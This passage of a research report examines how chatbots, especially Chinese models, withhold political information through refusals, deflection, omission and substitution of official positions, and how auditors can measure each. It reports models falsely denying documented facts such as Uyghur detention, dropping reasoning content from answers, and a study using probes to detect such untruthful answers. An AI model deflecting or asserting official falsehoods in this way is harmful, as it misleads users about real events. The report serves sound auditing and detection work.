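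Pan and Xu also tested whether the Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker, or more cautious about everything. They looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, which they considered less sensitive, on subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. They had checked that information on these topics was available through Baidu's censored search engine. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the gap with foreign models shrank. Weakness or general caution should have affected both sets of questions.

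The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that they can't rule out partial contributions from training data and engineering choices. They also kept the wording of each question fixed, so the study couldn't test whether calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" instead of an "artist" would change how often a model refuses to discuss him.

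### Newer models

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots.

The overall refusal rate also depends on what people ask. Dai and colleagues tested several models on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics, including freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals, so a low rate on this broad mixture is compatible with a 36% refusal rate on questions about Chinese politics.

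In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 2026 models to write social media posts in English based on 50 uncontroversial political claims and 50 factually grounded claims that were critical of China, such as that the Tiananmen protests were violently suppressed. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim at full strength.

| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
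|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

These results show that some Chinese models still strongly resisted criticizing China in July 2026, although GLM 5.2, also Chinese, showed very little resistance in this test. They aren't refusal rates, because a model could also fail by writing a watered-down post. They also can't be compared directly with Pan and Xu's results, which are based on answers to factual questions.

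Kimi K3 is an especially clear case of blocking outside the model. Its developer, Moonshot, returned a content-filter error for 55 of the 200 requests about China. Kimi failed to produce a full-strength post for about three-quarters of these requests, so the error accounts for only around a third of the failures.

### Why Chinese standards limit refusals

A Chinese developer can get into trouble if its model refuses too many questions or too few. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included thresholds for both. Its successor is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft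 the new standard.

Both documents call for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should not. The questions it should refuse cover 17 risks, ranging from subversion and separatism to pornography and age discrimination. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. With exactly 300 from each, the model passes if it refuses at least 285 (95%) of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 (5%) of the others.

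The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't safely pass by teaching its model to refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model is supposed to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" information.

The 90% threshold for acceptable answers depends on a list of 31 risks, including harm to the national image. If a model refuses a question about a shameful episode in Chinese history, the refusal counts against the 5% limit, but a frank answer might count as harming the national image. A vague answer or the official account could satisfy both requirements. The rules thus give developers a reason to replace refusals with deflection, omission or substitution, which are harder for users to notice. TC260's 2024 document also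 told providers to check users' input to guide the model towards "positive" content, a phrase that doesn't appear in the newer standard's requirements for models.

This is an inference from the rules, and confirming it would require testing the same models before and after the rules change. Some of the rules encourage the opposite, since both documents require developers to make answers more accurate and helpful. But they set no numerical target for accuracy or helpfulness, whereas a tester can count refusals. Neither document defines a refusal, so it's unclear whether a reply that changes the subject would count as one.

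The pressure may also be weaker than one would expect from the numbers, and not only because companies can choose easy questions for the second bank. In the 2025 standard, the 95% and 5% thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference", and according to a note with the English translation, it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are. The earlier thresholds didn't eliminate refusals on history. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek sometimes refused to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign.

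### Measuring the refusal rate

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of responses. An auditor should ask each question several times, because the same model may refuse once and answer the next time. In the NDSS study, questions that drew composed refusals did so in about three out of five runs on average. If a model refuses a question 60% of the time, a single test would miss the refusal 40% of the time, but five independent tests would all miss it 1% of the time. If the model refuses 10% of the time, five tests would all miss it 59% of the time.

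When a test asks each question several times, the share of questions blocked at least once can be much higher than the refusal rate. If a service blocks every question at random 20% of the time, it will have blocked about 67% of the questions at least once after five runs, although its refusal rate is still 20%. This is why the percentages in the table of Chinese services can't be compared with Pan and Xu's averages. Repeating those 145 questions in a hundred conversations reliably measures how a model handles them, but not how it handles other questions.

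Liu et al. and Quelle et al. count a filter's error messages as refusals. Otherwise, a heavily filtered service would look more open than it is.

The simplest way to detect refusals in text is a keyword rule. Pan and Xu looked for Chinese phrases meaning "sorry", "I cannot", "I do not know" and the like in responses of no more than 100 characters. The rule is easy to check and repeat, and it agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. But it counts an honest "I don't know" as a refusal, and it misses refusals that are long or worded unusually. The length limit also doesn't carry over between languages. DeepSeek's stock refusal in English is 115 characters long, so the rule would miss it. Pan and Xu therefore translated the English responses into Chinese before applying the rule.

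García-Ferrero and colleagues prefer a model judge because fixed patterns miss the evasive replies that Chinese models often give. This is a serious flaw when the aim is to find all withholding, but a keyword rule meant only to count refusals should ignore a paragraph of official talking points, which belongs under another form in this classification.

Model judges can understand unusual wording, but they also make mistakes. The judge used by Noels and colleagues labelled a Gemini reply as a refusal when it pointed out that Michael Collins could be either an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. It also sometimes counted replies as refusals when a model said it didn't know a person. Noels and colleagues suggest that these replies could still reflect extra caution about certain figures, but a judge can't establish that from the reply.

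With clear instructions, AI judges can do well on the basic yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues compared their two AI judges' labels with human labels for 480 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.94 between the AI and human labels and 0.89 between the two human coders.

The remaining errors matter more when the difference between refusal rates is small. If a method wrongly labels 3% of ordinary answers as refusals, BaiChuan's 60% will still be clearly higher than GPT-4o's 0%. But the same error would obscure the gap between GPT-5's 1.2% and DeepSeek's 2.5% in Dai and colleagues' monitoring. When rates are this low, someone should read every response the method labels a refusal and a sample of the rest.

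## Deflection and omission

A chatbot that never refuses a question can still leave people uninformed by changing the subject or leaving out the most important part of the answer. Searching for the word "sorry" won't find these responses, so an auditor first has to decide what an adequate answer would contain.

### Ways to withhold without refusing

SemEval-2026 Task 6 was a competition to detect evasive answers in interviews with US presidents. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one entry, reports that 10% of the replies in the training data were clear non-replies and 59% were ambivalent. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists the kinds of evasion that another entry looked for, including vague platitudes about the right topic, a jump to an unrelated topic, a move to a convenient tangent, and an answer to only one part of the question. Under this report's tests,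 the partial answer is usually an omission and the other three are deflections.

A chatbot can also send the user elsewhere, as Kimi did when it pointed Chinese petitioners to official channels. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. Noels and colleagues list this reply as a refusal, but here it counts as deflection because it contains no explicit refusal. If someone asks when the polls close, however, a link to the electoral commission may be the best answer rather than an evasion.

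Models from outside China often retreat to generalities too. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, researchers asked models for ratings on political issues. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59 of 122 survey questions. Most of its other replies were general overviews of the issue that left out the rating without acknowledging the omission, and allowing the model ten times as much text didn't help. Many people would nonetheless prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides on issues such as abortion.

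Omission is harder than deflection to see in a single answer, because the answer stays on the subject and everything in it may be true. A biography of Stalin could cover his childhood, his rise to power and the war against Germany without mentioning that he had huge numbers of people killed.

Software has trouble telling these forms apart. The models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) scored 80 out of 100 when sorting the presidents' replies into three levels of clarity, but 59 when choosing among nine types of evasion. The team had no time to adapt its method to the harder task, so a higher score is probably possible. The Duluth team's software mostly confused ambivalent replies with clear ones, a distinction on which human annotators also disagreed.

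### More partial answers in Chinese than in English

Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models withhold help differently in different languages. In their experiment, four Chinese models refused requests for help with lawful political activity in China much more often than otherwise identical requests about other places. The gap was about 62 percentage points in English and 18 in Chinese. Counting only refusals might therefore make the models seem far less restrictive in Chinese.

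Part of the explanation is that the models gave more evasive answers in Chinese. These answers, which the researchers call deflections, made up 23% of the models' political answers in Chinese and about 2% in English. They were disproportionately responses to requests about China, so the Chinese-language gap grew to 32 points when the researchers counted them as failures to help. Counting only refusals therefore understates how often the models failed to help. But 32 points is still about half the English gap, so the models seem to have treated China less differently when people wrote in Chinese.

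The 23% is a rough figure for partial answers, most of which would be omissions in this classification. The refusal total includes replies that only point to official channels, so the number of true deflections is unknown.

These partial answers are also very hard to label consistently. In the English part of the study, two AI reviewers each labelled 3,436 responses from all ten models. One called 383 responses partial and the other called 30 partial, and they agreed on only five. The gap between the reviewers was about as large as the gap between Chinese and English in the headline result. The researchers later resolved the English disagreements but still describe the Chinese labels as preliminary. The direction of the result is plausible, but the percentage could change a lot.

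The requests were also for help with a task, such as organising a petition. A model might handle a factual question about a past protest differently.

### What most models mention and one leaves out

Noels and colleagues looked for missing facts on a much larger scale. They analysed 156,486 responses in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name.

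Writing thousands of fact lists by hand was impractical, so the researchers used the models' own descriptions as the standard. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each description against three lists: international crimes such as genocide, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UN's development goals. For each item, it recorded whether the description presented the person as helping, harming, both or neither. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a point, the researchers counted an omission for any model that didn't. For example, if 12 of 14 models mentioned that a general had been accused of war crimes, the other two had omitted it. The rule also covers missing praise.

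In English, the models agreed on at least one criminal accusation against each of 310 figures born in a group of developed countries. GPT-4o left out at least one of these accusations for 9% of the figures. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more than the other models.

DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from other regions. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but its answers about them had a high rate of omissions. A ranking based on refusals alone would make it look like one of the most open Chinese models. Noels and colleagues found that models tended to rely on either refusal or omission, and rarely both.

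The evidence about Chinese figures is limited, though. Only nine of the 57 figures born in China had an agreed criminal accusation against them, so a single person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. The researchers also didn't adjust for answer length. The three models with high omission rates wrote shorter answers on average, so they may have left out some accusations because their answers were brief, not because they were selectively withholding information.

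The choice of models is another problem. Nine of the 14 come from the United States, France or Israel, and the panel includes two versions each of Gemini and Llama, whose answers are unlikely to be independent. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

The 80% rule can also hide omissions. Suppose all 14 models describe a Chinese official and the three Chinese models leave out the same crime. At most 11 of the 14 models (79%) can then mention it, which is just below the threshold, so the method records no omission. It could catch the omission if only one Chinese model left the crime out.

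All 14 models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the study's method is now more useful than its ranking.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

Neither method shows whether a model had the missing information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tried to find out by comparing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers.

The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and global warming.

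Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. This happened with none of the 20 comparison topics. Many of the 72 prompts involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Most of the 72 answers count as deflections here, since the researchers describe them as off-topic.

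For the less extreme cases, the researchers divided the number of topic keywords in the answer by the number in the reasoning. The ratio was higher for the comparison topics, and the difference was statistically significant.

To find out what R1 had left out, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. They then compared the words in the two answers. "Government" was less frequent in R1's real answers on 77 broad topics and more frequent on 29. For specific events, "oversight" was less frequent in 18 cases and more frequent in five, and "transparency" was among the words most often missing altogether. "Innovation", however, was more frequent in R1's real answers on 49 broad topics and less frequent on 17. The researchers note that the word is also a favourite of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's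 newspaper.

This word comparison is the weakest part of the study. The words missing most often include "comment", "objective" and "dimension", which a model would naturally use while planning an answer, for example in a note to be objective and consider several dimensions of the issue. V3 received this planning as its prompt and could easily have repeated the words. V3 also isn't a neutral standard, because Naseh and colleagues found that it censors too, though less than R1.

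The 72 off-topic answers are better evidence because they don't depend on V3, but the comparison group of 20 topics is small. If R1 went off-topic on 11% of all subjects, sensitive or not, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no off-topic answers among 20. The comparison topics also included very famous events, such as the 9/11 attacks, and R1 may write more focused answers about those.

### Why displayed reasoning is imperfect evidence of knowledge

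A model's reasoning is generated text and can contain mistakes, so it is not a reliable record of what the model knows, and an answer that omits part of it is not necessarily censored. For example, a model that guesses a wrong date in its reasoning improves its answer by leaving the date out.

Models also leave things out of their answers when politics isn't involved. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that a wrong option was correct. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of these cases. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 23.7%. A gap between reasoning and answer is therefore normal, and an auditor would need to show that it is larger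 for political subjects than for others.

In another 11.8% of Young's cases, the model chose the option that the hint suggested, but no hint-related words appeared in either place. Reasoning can therefore leave out something that influenced the answer. The true figure may be lower, because Young's keyword search would miss paraphrases.

R1 also skipped its reasoning in the censored responses that Naseh and colleagues collected, where an auditor would most want to see it. A study of differences between a model's reasoning and its answers would therefore leave those responses out.

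Asking the same question many times is often a better test of what a model knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually gave false answers about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs but sometimes answered correctly. If a model gives a specific, accurate account in one conversation out of ten, it probably has the information, although a single correct detail could be a lucky guess. Ten bad answers don't show whether the model lacks the information or withholds it every time.

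### Measuring fact coverage

Fact coverage, the share of the reference list that an answer conveys, requires no theory about what the model knows.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and gets this answer: "In spring 1989, students, later joined by workers, gathered in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. They called for political reform and an end to corruption. The government declared martial law in May, and the protests ended in June."

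Every sentence is true, but a reader could not tell from the answer that the army killed anyone. To see whether the chatbot is equally vague about similar events elsewhere, the auditor also asks what happened in Gwangju in 1980, when the South Korean army crushed another democracy movement. The table compares the answer above with an invented 200-word answer about Gwangju.

| Fact | Beijing, 1989 | In the answer? | Gwangju, 1980 | In the answer? |
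|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who protested | Students, later joined by workers | Yes | Students, later joined by other residents | Yes |
| Their demands | Political reform and action against corruption | Yes | Democracy and an end to martial law | Yes |
| Martial law | The government declared it in Beijing in May | Yes | The military extended it to the whole country in May | Yes |
| Use of troops | The army advanced on the square on 3–4 June | No | Paratroopers moved against protesters on 18 May | Yes |
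| Killings | Soldiers shot unarmed civilians | No | Soldiers shot unarmed civilians | Yes |
| Death toll | Disputed, from hundreds to thousands | No | Disputed, from under 200 to about 2,000 | Yes |
| Punishment | The authorities arrested many protesters and executed some | No | The authorities arrested many protesters and jailed some | No |
| Remembrance | The government bans public commemoration | No | 18 May later became an official memorial day | Yes |

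Coverage is 3/8 (37.5%) for Beijing and 7/8 (87.5%) for Gwangju, a gap of 50 percentage points. One pair of questions is weak evidence, because one list may be harder than the other. An auditor should put many pairs to several models. If every model covers Beijing less well than Gwangju, the Beijing list is probably harder.

The auditor should count a fact only if a reader could learn it from the answer. "The army restored order" refers to the events of 4 June but doesn't convey that soldiers shot civilians. In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) gave three models 157 practical tasks, such as dealing with a computer virus, in English and Bengali, and fixed the required points before running any of them. The models almost never left out a critical point completely, and the omission rate was practically the same in both languages. But coverage of the critical points was five percentage points lower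 in Bengali, because the two smaller models more often gave incomplete or incorrect information. Counting only complete omissions would have missed this difference.

The tasks weren't political, so the study also shows that a model can have lower coverage in one language just because it is weaker in that language. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models, had no such gap.

Some facts matter more than others, but an answer about Tiananmen that leaves out only the killings scores 87.5%, the same as one that leaves out only the declaration of martial law. Roy marked a point as critical if leaving it out would by itself create a serious risk, defeat the purpose of the task or badly distort the conclusion. The killings would clearly meet a test like this. An auditor can mark the critical facts in advance and report their coverage separately.

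An average can also hide how often a chatbot deflects. A chatbot that covers 50% of the facts on average could be giving half the facts every time, or complete answers half the time and deflections the other half. An auditor should therefore report how often coverage is zero. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models describe political photographs. They scored each description as pass or fail, and it passed only if it conveyed every expected fact and contained no false claims. This rule is strict and easy to explain, but a description with seven of eight expected facts gets the same result as one with none.

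### Allowing for length

Longer answers have room for more facts. The invented answer about Beijing has 36 words and the one about Gwangju has 200, so some of the gap may come from length alone.

Dividing the number of facts by the number of words would make the comparison worse. The Beijing answer, which leaves out a massacre, would score higher than the Gwangju answer, with about 8.3 facts per 100 words compared with 3.5.

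A better approach is to ask both questions again and request about 150 words each time. Suppose the chatbot now conveys four of the eight facts about Beijing and six about Gwangju. The gap falls from 50 points to 25, which suggests that length accounted for roughly half of it. The auditor should still report the original figure, because it is closer to what people get when they don't specify a length.

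Researchers who can't ask again can use a statistical model to adjust for word count. When Roy did this, the Bengali gap for Google's Gemma model shrank from 6.8 to 5.5 points, while the gap for Qwen stayed at about nine points. Word counts also aren't directly comparable across languages. Roy's Bengali prompts used 12% more words than the English ones to make the same request.

But Roy points out that the language of the request affects the length of the answer. Political audits have the same problem. If a developer trains a model to say as little as possible about Tiananmen, its short answers withhold information, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect the auditor wants to measure. The adjusted gap is best read as the part that isn't due to brevity.

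### Fixed lists or agreement among models

With a fixed fact list, researchers have to decide what belongs in each biography. The 80% rule avoids this and can cover thousands of people in several languages, but it measures how unusual an answer is compared with other models' answers. If most models repeat a false accusation, the rule penalises the model that leaves it out, and if nearly all of them omit something important, the rule does not detect the omission. The standard also changes whenever the researchers add or remove a model.

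A fixed list of facts can include ones that every model leaves out, and later researchers can reuse it on newer models. However, it takes a lot of work, and the choice of facts can tilt the results. A list about Tiananmen with five separate facts about the killings would make one omission look like five. People who disagree about politics should review the list before the test, ideally using sources that no language model wrote.

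Casademunt and colleagues combined the two methods. GPT-4.1-mini answered each of 90 questions 20 times, and software split the answers into individual facts and merged the duplicates. The researchers kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For each answer under test, Gemini 3 Flash then marked every fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. Marking contradictions separately distinguishes missing facts from false claims.

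This is much quicker than writing the lists by hand, and the lists stay the same from one test to the next. They still depend on a single American model, GPT-4.1-mini, so they won't include anything it habitually leaves out. Even when combined, ten answers to each question from one small Qwen3 model contained only 26% of the facts. The figure would presumably be higher for a random selection of questions about China, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3 had already answered inaccurately.

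A fixed list of facts is stronger evidence that a particular model withholds particular facts, because anyone can check each one against the answer. Agreement among models is more useful for finding where to look. An auditor could run the 80% rule on several thousand public figures, pick out the people the models differ on most, and write careful lists for them. The sample should also include some people the models all agree on, since the models may all be leaving out the same thing.

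## Substitution: false claims and official positions given as answers

Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many of them, but the other recent Chinese models mostly answered, and they often endorsed the Chinese government's position. Some also criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main documented areas of abuse.

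Substitution includes giving an official position instead of an answer, inventing a fact, and denying something true that the question takes for granted. An auditor has to check these in different ways.

### Inventions, denials and official positions

Inventions are the easiest to check. Any encyclopedia will show that Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist.

An auditor should judge a denial by what it implies, because a denial can be literally accurate and still mislead. Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist who spent most of the years from 1979 to 1997 in Chinese prisons. One Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" indicating that he was a democracy activist, and added that everyone should obey the law and safeguard social stability. The first part may be accurate, because Chinese officials presumably don't describe Wei that way, but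 it would leave a reader doubting that he was an activist at all.

A model should deny a question's premise when the premise is false. If someone asks which novel won Liu Xiaobo the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model should reply that he won the Peace Prize. A test should therefore include some questions with false premises. If a model corrects those but accepts true premises about obscure scientists, its denials of true premises about dissidents are more suspicious.

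Official positions are the hardest to score fairly, because there is often no agreed answer to check them against. When Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots to compare "Chinese-style democracy" with Western systems, all three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" and described multiparty systems as "manipulated by money and interest groups". These answers are a problem because they present one side of an argument as its conclusion. But we can't look up which system is better in an encyclopedia, and many people in Western democracies also complain about money in politics.

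Many topics also mix disputed judgements with settled facts. Qwen told the same testers that reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs were "baseless speculation" and called the sites vocational training centres. Extensive evidence shows that China detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, so the denial is false. Whether China's treatment of them amounts to genocide is a disputed legal question. The US government has called it genocide, while the UN human rights office has said that it may amount to crimes against humanity. A chatbot that explains this disagreement shouldn't lose marks for not using the word "genocide".

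If a government's denial were enough to make a claim contested, almost any fact could become a matter of opinion, including the killings around Tiananmen Square. A workable rule is to treat a claim as contested only if the dispute is about values, law or definitions, or if people who are free to examine the evidence still disagree about what happened.

Auditors will apply even that rule differently, depending on their own politics. Ozerov acknowledges this, and classes an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, presents the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values. An answer that credits China with a huge fall in extreme poverty could therefore have a pro-China lean and still be true. The score measures political leaning and should not be read as an error rate.

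The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics, and those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused, so the remainder combines several forms of control. Balance is also a poor standard where the facts are clear, because an answer that gave equal weight to the evidence of mass detention and to the denial of it would be misleading.

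A single phrase can also carry an official position. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, used Chinese government terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China during routine tasks. Such wording need not come directly from Beijing, since the international standard for country codes, which much software relies on, lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China".

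Official positions are much easier to identify when they have nothing to do with the question. CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the country in the question altogether.

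### How often answers were completely inaccurate

Pan and Xu also measured how often a response was completely inaccurate, meaning that it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had the lowest rates among the Chinese models, at about 8%, which is within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%. The difference between the two groups therefore comes from DeepSeek and Ernie Bot. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of this comparison because they sometimes answered Chinese questions in English, and translating those answers could introduce errors.

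BaiChuan's 8% inaccuracy rate may make it look more accurate than it is. It refused about 60% of the time, and most of those refusals can't have counted as inaccurate, or the rate would have been far higher. If the 8% is a share of all responses, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate. The same calculation gives about 34% for DeepSeek and 9% for ChatGLM. A model that refuses often has fewer chances to be wrong, so an audit should report false answers both as a share of all responses and as a share of the questions the model tried to answer.

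The measure also counts answers that aren't substitution. Some are evasive, such as the one about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others are ordinary mistakes, and the foreign models' rates give a rough idea of how common those are. The measure might also miss some substitution, such as an answer that correctly called Liu a writer and Nobel laureate but claimed that he retired to Norway, because that answer isn't completely inaccurate. The true rate of substitution could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

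The accuracy labels agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, compared with over 90% for the refusal labels, so differences of two or three points between models mean little. DeepSeek's rate was 12 to 16 points above those of the foreign models, which labelling errors are less likely to explain. But Pan and Xu didn't test how often the same models were wrong about equally obscure subjects outside politics, so some of the gap could still be due to gaps in DeepSeek's knowledge.

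### Suppression or ignorance

Casademunt and colleagues tried to separate ignorance from suppression by looking for knowledge that a model has but usually doesn't reveal.

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered all 960 five times each. Of the 100 questions it answered least accurately, ten were used to adjust the study's methods and 90 were saved for the test. In the test, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, each answered every question ten times. A model judge compared each answer with a list of reference facts and gave it an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

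The models occasionally answered correctly, which suggested that they had the information, so the researchers tried to draw out more of it with methods such as changing how they presented the questions or further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The extra training raised the share of known facts that the smaller model gave over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The training material contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must have learned those facts earlier.

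This is much stronger evidence of suppression than a single bad answer. The researchers also tested the most effective ways of presenting the questions on three much larger Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three scored below 30 for honesty when asked normally. When the questions were presented in these ways, their scores rose considerably, and false claims and refusals became less common.

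However, none of the methods eliminated false answers, and one of them made the smaller Qwen3 model produce more, so an auditor still has to check the answers. A model might also criticize the Chinese government in response to cues that the tester wants criticism. An auditor could test for this by asking about an invented massacre. If the model confirms that too, its answers about real events are weaker evidence of knowledge.

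The scores don't show how often Chinese models say false things about China in general, partly because the researchers preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over questions that Qwen3-32B always refused.

The researchers also tested whether software could detect the false answers. The simplest method was to show a model one of its own answers, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model answered yes more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

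Another method was a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a text. The researchers trained it on pairs of examples in which the model had instructions to be either truthful or deceptive. None of the examples concerned Chinese politics. The probe did nearly as well as the self-check on the smaller model and somewhat worse on the larger one. It also needs less computation, because the model doesn't have to write out a verdict.

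These results apply to fairly clear cases. An answer counted as truthful if it had an honesty score above 50, included more than half of the listed facts and contained no contradictions. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and included no more than half of the facts. The researchers excluded answers on which these measures conflicted, including some that a human reader would also find hard to classify. An answer could count as untruthful because it was evasive and gave little information, so the detectors may have been detecting omissions as well as falsehoods.

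Still, the self-check can help show whether an answer came from a lack of information. A model that rejects its own answer on review probably has better information. If it accepts the answer, it may lack better information, or the same training may have affected both its answer and its verdict.

Comparing a censored model with one derived from it is less conclusive. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This doesn't prove that the DeepSeek model contained information about the camps, because developers often distil a model's answers into another model that already has knowledge of its own. Casademunt and colleagues left a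 version of R1 distilled into Meta's Llama out of their study because it gave false answers much less often than R1 did, and they suspected that Llama was the reason.

### The US government's tests for official narratives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Its newest published scores are for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. In response to questions in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and minimal shares in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

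If CAISI lists four talking points for a question about Xinjiang, for example, and a model's answer agrees with one of them, the answer scores 25%. The model's overall score is the average across all the questions. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship and describes higher scores as "more censored". But under its definition, a model that refused every question would presumably score zero, since a refusal agrees with none of the talking points. In this report's classification, the score mostly reflects substitution and narrative flooding.

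CAISI's earlier evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025) gives some of the underlying numbers in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. For English-speaking users of V3.1, the difference was smaller than "four times as many" suggests.

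The 12% for V3.1 and the 26% for Kimi aren't comparable, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two evaluations. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the results don't include the effects of any filters in DeepSeek's app that block or replace answers.

All of these models are now old. CAISI tested newer Chinese models in 2026, but its reports on them contain no narrative scores. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) covers capabilities and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks.

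CAISI isn't a neutral evaluator. It lists among its tasks representing US interests abroad and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The test also covers only one foreign government's narratives, so an American model could repeat every official position of the US government and still get an excellent score.

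Political leaders may also influence when results appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results remained unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leadership was undecided.

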